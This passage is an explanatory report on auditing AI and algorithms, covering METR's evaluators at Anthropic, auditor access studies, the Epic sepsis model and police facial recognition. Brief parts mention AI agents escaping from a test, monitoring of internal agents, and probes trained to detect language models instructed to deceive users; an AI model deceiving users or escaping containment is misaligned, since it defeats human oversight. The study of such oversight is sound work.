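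The most obvious worry about embedded evaluators is that they will come to sympathise with the company, because they share an office with its staff and hear its side of every dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it embedded evaluators there. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

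METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the February to March exercise. In its defence, it can point to its funding rules, its conflict-of-interest policy, under which it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove, and its criticisms of the February and August reports. These criticisms are some evidence of independence, though METR agreed with Anthropic on the question with the highest stakes, whether the July models were dangerous. That agreement is not a sign of bias, since an independent evaluator might well have reached the same view.

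Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then judge the quality of an investigation, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. People would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

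The argument is convincing, but the Anthropic assessment largely fails the test. Cotra wrote in September that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret the incident about as well as its authors could. Readers of the November assessment cannot do this, because the evidence that most influenced METR is missing.

A second, related objection is that redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. The company says it redacts partly for safety, since faster progress at other developers could add to the danger. But the same information would be valuable to competitors, so almost any redaction that could be justified on safety grounds could also be justified on commercial grounds, and vice versa. An outsider cannot tell which reason Anthropic acted on.

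Some people who wanted fewer redactions still think the deal was worth making. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get a report at all. But he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full version.

Brundage and colleagues propose a less drastic solution. Auditors would publish a redacted report and give the complete one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator. This would protect trade secrets from competitors without letting the company alone decide what its critics may reveal. However, it requires a legal duty to give the regulator the complete report, and a regulator with the expertise to understand it.

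Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks seems weakest here, because bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay. METR can publish its disagreement, but it cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. The essay also calls the plan so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That goes too far, because Anthropic has given METR material that METR then used to contradict the company in public.

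The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so the six people at Anthropic are equivalent to nearly a quarter of them, and METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well. If the same few researchers check every large developer, they may also miss the same kinds of problems at each one.

Anthropic plans to use more evaluators, including Hugging Face, with which it was in early discussions in October. Larger firms such as Accenture can supply staff more easily, but they may know less about how advanced models fail. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage because less experienced people could rerun them whenever the developer changes the model.

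### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels to give readers a way to tell a six-day visit from an eleven-week one, or a test of a model from an investigation of a company. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Other authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate.

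The levels mainly differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly speak only about the properties of a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the whole company.
- **Level 3** reduces the number of assumptions further and covers a fuller range of systems, processes and risks.
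- **Level 4** is strict enough for the auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent it uses internally. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description and test the monitoring system it provides. At the second, the auditor might also examine logs and interview the engineers who respond to alerts. At the fourth, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not doctored the logs or hidden unmonitored agents.

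Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think levels three and four are technically or organisationally feasible yet. Nobody can currently give the public strong assurance against a developer determined to deceive its auditors.

METR's work on acceleration seems closest to the second level. The evaluators saw private reports and internal data, and looked at how Anthropic does research rather than at one model. They still relied on the company for most of the numbers, and their scope was much narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which covers four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. An assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up provides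 almost no information about whether its chatbot harms vulnerable users.

An evaluator embedded at an AI developer cannot see what happens to people after they close the chat window, or uses of the system that the developer cannot observe. The developer may have little evidence of harms in these cases.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Developers resist giving access partly because nobody has known how much an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They treated model access, data (the number of questions the auditor can put to the model) and computing power as three resources, and tested whether more of one can make up for less of another.

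To simulate an auditor, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reach a conclusion, such as whether an answer was a lie, using only the information the auditor may see. At the lowest level of access, this was only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw scores behind the answer, and then the "hidden layers", the intermediate steps of the model's calculation, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers varied the number of questions and the size of the probe separately, and repeated each combination 64 times.

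The researchers gave the probe three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.20 is off by 0.05. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and let the probe see between four and 100 answers from each.

Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of questions. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without seeing the internals. The result supports the New York approach of calculating bias from applicants' results without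 inspecting the software.

The second task was to catch a developer who secretly reports the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

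A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of questions or the probe's size. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 questions per model helped little.

This result suggests a weakness in New York's law. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of outcomes from an employer is in much the same position as the probe that received only yes or no answers. The auditor's calculation may be correct, but the auditor cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether they belong to the right applicants.

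For the third task, the researchers used four large language models with publicly available weights, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They used transcripts in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and tested whether it could classify the reply as a lie or not.

Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98. For this task, a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing one layer.

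Results differed considerably across the four models. Given only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on Google's. A rule requiring the same access from every developer could therefore be too strict for one and too weak for another.

The probes did far worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, the score was close to guessing in a setting where the model, under pressure, chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, probably because the probe had learned features specific to lies told on command. An auditor who used these results to claim that a lie detector was 99% accurate would badly mislead people about how it would perform in practice.

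These are simulations, and the models in the first two tasks were tiny. Better methods might also get more out of the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor can achieve. The study also leaves out access to documents, which mattered most at Anthropic. METR learned of the gap between the public and private risk reports by reading documents, and could not have found it by asking the model more questions. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers could extend their method to documents and logs.

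The findings give developers and auditors something to negotiate over. A developer that refuses to share its model's internals could offer many more free queries to an auditor checking for discrimination, though this would not be a reasonable offer to an auditor who suspects the developer of faking the answers. The findings also suggest dividing the work, with many independent auditors checking for unfair treatment from outside and a few embedded teams investigating deception.

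### What developers now have to do

Until 2026, large developers mostly decided for themselves whether to give outside evaluators access. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, did not require a report even of the Hugging Face breach, which involved agents that had escaped from a test. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", a narrow category centred on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

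Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. A year is a long time between audits in this industry. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic in 2026 makes about as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in 24. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with a new review after a major release or serious incident and automated checks of the parts that change from week to week. They also recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

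The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies sooner but is voluntary. Its six signatories agreed to bring in an external auditor by 31 December. Anthropic, one of the six, describes this as a promise to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A developer might therefore satisfy the accord by hiring either an accounting firm to check whether it had followed its own written procedures or a team like METR's to spend months looking for risks it had not considered.

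The accord does not define independence or set qualifications for evaluators, so each developer can largely decide what its promise means. Three months is also a short time to find an evaluator, agree on access and negotiate a contract, especially when the best-known evaluators are already busy. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably met the deadline with their existing arrangements. Companies without such arrangements may have to accept whichever evaluator is available.

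Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of auditors verifying developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks outside teams should for now produce evidence, much as scientists do, and standards can follow. The pymetrics auditors could give a clear answer because the four-fifths rule specified exactly what to calculate, but no comparable rule exists for deciding whether a model might escape human control.

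Brundage and colleagues propose building the standards and the profession at the same time. They want an accreditation scheme for frontier auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, particularly for health and defence, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits before any general law made them compulsory.

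## A sepsis warning system tested by the hospitals that bought it

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the developer lets them see. But a hospital that tests software it has bought already has much of the evidence of harm in its own patient records. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and found that it did much worse than the vendor had reported.

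### What the model predicted and what Epic reported

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The software comes with a sepsis model. The original version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, including whether the patient is on antibiotics. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

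Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters that took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 customers were using it.

Epic reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

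A good AUC at one hospital may not carry over to another. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a certain blood test only when they suspect an infection, while doctors at hospital B order it for everyone. A model built at A will treat the test as a strong warning sign and raise false alarms at B. External validation is meant to catch this problem by testing a model on data from a place or period that its builders did not use.

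### The University of Michigan study

Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021 and described it as the first independent one. They studied roughly 38,500 hospital stays by more than 27,000 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results.

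The researchers used a definition of sepsis close to the ones that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. By that definition, patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The researchers removed scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

Michigan Medicine sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all patients. Those percentages imply roughly the following numbers of hospital stays:

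| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 840 | 6,090 | 6,930 |
| **No alert** | 1,710 | 29,860 | 31,570 |
| **Total** | 2,550 | 35,950 | 38,500 |

Staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,930 divided by 840), assuming they checked each patient only once, at the first alert. In practice, a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. A flagged patient had only a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with 7% for the average patient, and a patient with no alert still had a 5% chance.

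Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. At that rate, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom doctors had overlooked.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

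### Alerts that came after the doctors had acted

Epic's figures were higher partly because of how the company defined a case. It identified sepsis from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Sepsis that no clinician recognised was unlikely to be billed for, so such cases would usually not count against the model if it missed them too.

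The timing of the alerts was a more serious problem. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record, and at 9:15 the model raises the patient's score. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The alert would count as almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

A second Michigan study measured how much this mattered, using the records of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted every score from the hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a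 blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model seems to have been picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

The researchers could do this because a hospital's records show when each score appeared, when the doctor ordered each test and drug, and which patients turned out to have sepsis. A vendor has these records only for hospitals that share them. Epic had data from the three health systems that helped it develop the model, so it could presumably have run a similar check. Its choice of method was therefore part of the problem, along with its limited access.

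Even a hospital that has the data can misjudge the model. If the Michigan researchers had counted every score, they would have got an AUC of 0.87, better than Epic's own figures, and might have concluded that the model was excellent.

### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company considered the threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and suit ordinary doctors and nurses better.

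Raising the alert threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can only increase the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already two-thirds. It also wouldn't change the AUC, which compares patients' scores without using the threshold. The original model used the same formula for every customer, so a hospital could not fix the scores by tuning.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is Epic's best argument, since an early alert could save some of those patients' lives. Whether the benefit justifies checking 38 people for each patient found depends on how long a check takes and what else the nurses would be doing. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also stop paying attention to the real ones.

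The researchers also complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. Both descriptions can be correct, because only customers could see the documents. But a hospital can't learn from the formula how well it works on its own patients.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic likewise told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no universally accepted definition (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

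A later test of Epic's revised model shows how much the results can depend on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 sepsis cases, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

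Changing the definition shifted the AUC by 0.09 in that test, but the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was 0.13 to 0.20. In the second Michigan study, leaving out the late scores lowered the AUC by at least 0.25. This suggests that timing mattered more than the definition, though the comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and versions of the model.

### The revised model

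Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The new model combines the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function.

Wong and Singh were also part of the team that carried out the largest independent test of the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

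| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **AUC before clinicians had acted** | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| **Threshold that catches 60% of cases** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Flagged patients who had sepsis** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count** | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site, where the original's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own testing, so this time its figures were about right.

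The table also shows why one hospital's test is a poor guide for another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis more easily when patients already have it on arrival than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. The two sites with the lowest AUCs, Michigan and Oregon, were large academic hospitals that take the most complex patients.

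As the last row shows, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before their blood count came back, because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

False alarms remain common. At Michigan, staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, the same as in 2021, although they would find a larger share of the cases. If each alert is counted separately, and is considered true only if sepsis follows within 12 hours, the four health systems would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts for each true one.

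One weakness of this study is that the alerts were live. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders are among the signs of infection used in Sepsis-3. The model could then be credited with predicting cases that its own alerts helped create. Wong and colleagues found no real change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect is unlikely to be large.

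Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, but clinicians could not see the scores. With the threshold at 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. It flagged 21% of patients, and about one in nine of those had sepsis.

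The AUC in the silent test was 0.89, partly because about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. It is easy to give a person with a sprained ankle a lower score than one with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who were sicker and more alike, the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that wants the model mainly for its wards can probably expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

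Epic has said that the 2021 study does not reflect the updated model's performance, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. That is fair, but by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. Michigan Medicine relied on the original for its alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results.

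### Accuracy and patient outcomes

None of these tests measured whether patients were better or worse off because of the model. That depends partly on what doctors do, since they may catch a case the model misses or ignore a correct alert. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary treatment.

According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has suggested that alerts from Epic's model improve outcomes. The study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But it used billing codes to identify cases, and the hospital may have started to notice milder ones. If 20 out of 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then recognise 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 13% even though the same number of patients die.

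Hospitals could test whether the alerts reduce deaths better than anyone else, because they know which patients died. They could, for example, switch on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and compare the death rate among all patients there with the rate in the other wards. Counting all patients would avoid having to determine who had sepsis.

It would also help with a gap in the hospital's records. Wong and colleagues note that their definition leaves out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, who may be the patients who most needed an alert. The hospital is in a similar position to the bank that never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

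### Which hospitals test the models they buy

An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to check such models locally. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US government health technology office ONC, reports that 71% of hospitals in a 2024 survey used predictive AI. Of these, 82% said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and 15% did not know whether anyone had. Testing for bias was less common, at 74%.

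These figures probably make testing look more thorough than it is. Hospitals described their own practices, only about half of those invited took part, and the survey did not cover how they had tested. A hospital that counted alerts sent after the doctor had already acted could truthfully say it had checked the model's accuracy.

The hospitals that test least tend to be small, rural, independent or government-owned. The survey gives the share of each kind that had tested all or most of its models in 2024:

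| | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of a multi-hospital system** | 76% | 62% |
| **Independent** | 41% | 31% |
| **Urban** | 75% | 61% |
| **Rural** | 60% | 50% |
| **Critical access (small and remote)** | 59% | 47% |
| **Government-owned** | 53% | 43% |

Independent hospitals are falling further behind members of hospital systems in testing for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

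Money seems to explain much of this. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. Poorer hospitals often lack suitable computer systems, processes for managing AI products and staff with the right expertise, according to *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*. Paige Nong, who led a study of the 2023 survey, told the University of Minnesota that this "growing digital divide" threatens patient safety.

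Hospitals are meanwhile buying more AI that is harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in the previous year. The most common use was writing notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but finding a mistake in a note usually requires knowing what was said in the conversation.

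Even with enough money, the smallest hospitals would have too few sepsis cases to test the model quickly. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 40 of them develop sepsis. If the model catches 24, its measured success rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

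Small hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their records. They would also need to publish separate results for each hospital with enough data, since a good average could hide one hospital where the model fails, just as New York's pooled bias audits can hide a disparity at one employer.

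## Facial recognition sold to police

Hospitals could check Epic's sepsis model because they held the patients' records, but people whose faces the police search have no comparable records. Researchers and campaigners carried out the early checks on facial recognition by using the software as ordinary customers would, without asking the vendor's permission. They found serious errors, and several vendors then improved their products. Police procedures were much harder to examine from outside, and the public has learned about wrongful arrests largely through lawsuits.

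### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii.

The existing sets of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% in one set and 86% in another), so a product could score well on them while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the photos through the three products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

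| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's product got about 154 of the 1,270 faces wrong, and about 94 of those were darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the photos. A buyer who saw only the last column would have known that the product was 88% accurate, but not that most of its errors were on darker-skinned women.

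Poor photos could have explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The researchers separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access and could not establish the cause of the errors. They suspected that the vendors' training data included too few faces like the ones their products got wrong, but none of the three companies said what data it had used.

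Gebru's listed employer was Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product did best. This possible conflict of interest is less worrying than it would be in an audit done at a company's invitation, because anyone could download the same kind of portraits from parliamentary websites and repeat the test.

### What the vendors did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before making them public. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

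| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% |
| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were closer to the other three companies' rates from before the first study than to their rates after it.

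Public criticism seems to have led the companies it named to improve their products. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their new versions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. The three named companies could also have tuned their products to portraits of politicians, since the paper explained how to collect the photos, although the researchers had not released them.

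IBM also published its own repeat of the test, in which the error rate for darker-skinned women was only 3.5%. The rate was lower mainly because IBM counted only the answers its software was at least 99% confident about, while the researchers counted every answer. Amazon soon made a similar argument about a product it sold to police.

### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched in 2016. It can guess a person's sex, but police use it to compare a photo of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, started using it in 2017, and officers told Frontline that it helped them identify suspects quickly (Boghani, 2020, *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*).

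Rekognition gives each pair of faces it compares a similarity score out of 100. A confidence threshold is the lowest score the software will report. Suppose a detective searches with a picture from a shop's camera, and the five closest faces in the database score 96, 91, 87, 84 and 81. The detective sees all five people if the threshold is 80, one if it is 95, and nobody if it is 99. A high threshold keeps more innocent people off the list, but it can also hide the culprit. A score of 96 does not mean a 96% chance of having the right person, since the culprit may not be in the database.

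In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. *Hear no evil, see no evil*, published on the ACLU of Massachusetts's Privacy SOS site, notes that people of colour made up 20% of Congress but 40% of the false matches. The racial makeup of the arrest photos could explain part of that gap.

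The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. Amazon replied that this was the wrong setting for public safety and that it recommended 99%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon then ran a similar test at 99%, with a database more than 30 times as large, and the software misidentified no members of Congress (Biometric Update, *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*).

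Amazon's advice had been inconsistent. Another company statement about the ACLU's test recommended a threshold of "at least 95%" for police. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that in June 2017 Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office had published instructions for searching arrest photos that set the threshold at 85%.

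The argument resumed in January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini published their results. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* objected that they had tested an old version and the wrong feature. AWS said that guessing a person's sex is "facial analysis", which uses different technology and training data from the "facial recognition" that police use. The company had run its latest version on 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold.

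AWS was right that mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from mistaking her for a wanted criminal, and Raji and Buolamwini's figures do not measure how often Rekognition would make the second error. But AWS published only the headline results of its own tests, so outsiders could not check them as they could check Gender Shades. Its defence also depended on police using the 99% confidence threshold.

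### What police did with the threshold

A spokesperson for the Washington County sheriff's office, then the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The Washington Post later found, according to Business Insider, that deputies saw five possible matches for every search, however low the scores, and did not see the scores. According to POGO's *About-Face*, Amazon had worked with the county to develop this kind of list.

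The ACLU's test, which used an 80% confidence threshold, was therefore stricter than practice in Washington County. A deputy searching for someone who was not in the database would still see five faces, all belonging to people innocent of that crime.

The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. It told Gizmodo that it treated the results as leads, that people made the identification, and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. If officers check every lead properly, a low threshold mostly adds to their work. But the software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so comparing the two photos is not an independent check.

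### What Amazon knew about its customers

Amazon could not say much about how police used Rekognition. Teresa Carlson, the AWS vice president for public-sector customers, said in July 2018 that "we often don't know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for" (FedScoop's *Amazon ‘unwaveringly committed’ to government customers despite employee protests, Teresa Carlson says*). Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said in a September 2019 interview that he did not think the company knew how many police departments used facial recognition. He also said that the vast majority of the users Amazon knew about followed its guidance, and that nobody had ever reported misuse by police (Frontline's *Andy Jassy*).

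The first of those claims is hard to reconcile with the Washington County case. Amazon might have been able to check the claim, because Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, but the company would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used. It also said that ignoring its advice to use a 99% threshold did not count as irresponsible use, even though its defence depended on that setting.

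The lack of complaints is also weak evidence. Jassy said that people who feel wrongly accused tend to make it known, but they can complain about facial recognition only if they know police used it. Boghani describes a man facing drug charges in Florida in 2016 whose arrest report did not mention the software. He learned about it only when he questioned the detectives under oath.

### The moratorium

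Amazon tightened its legal terms in early 2020. According to AWS, the new terms required police who used Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose that use publicly and summarise their safeguards for civil liberties. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police use of its facial recognition for a year. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it.

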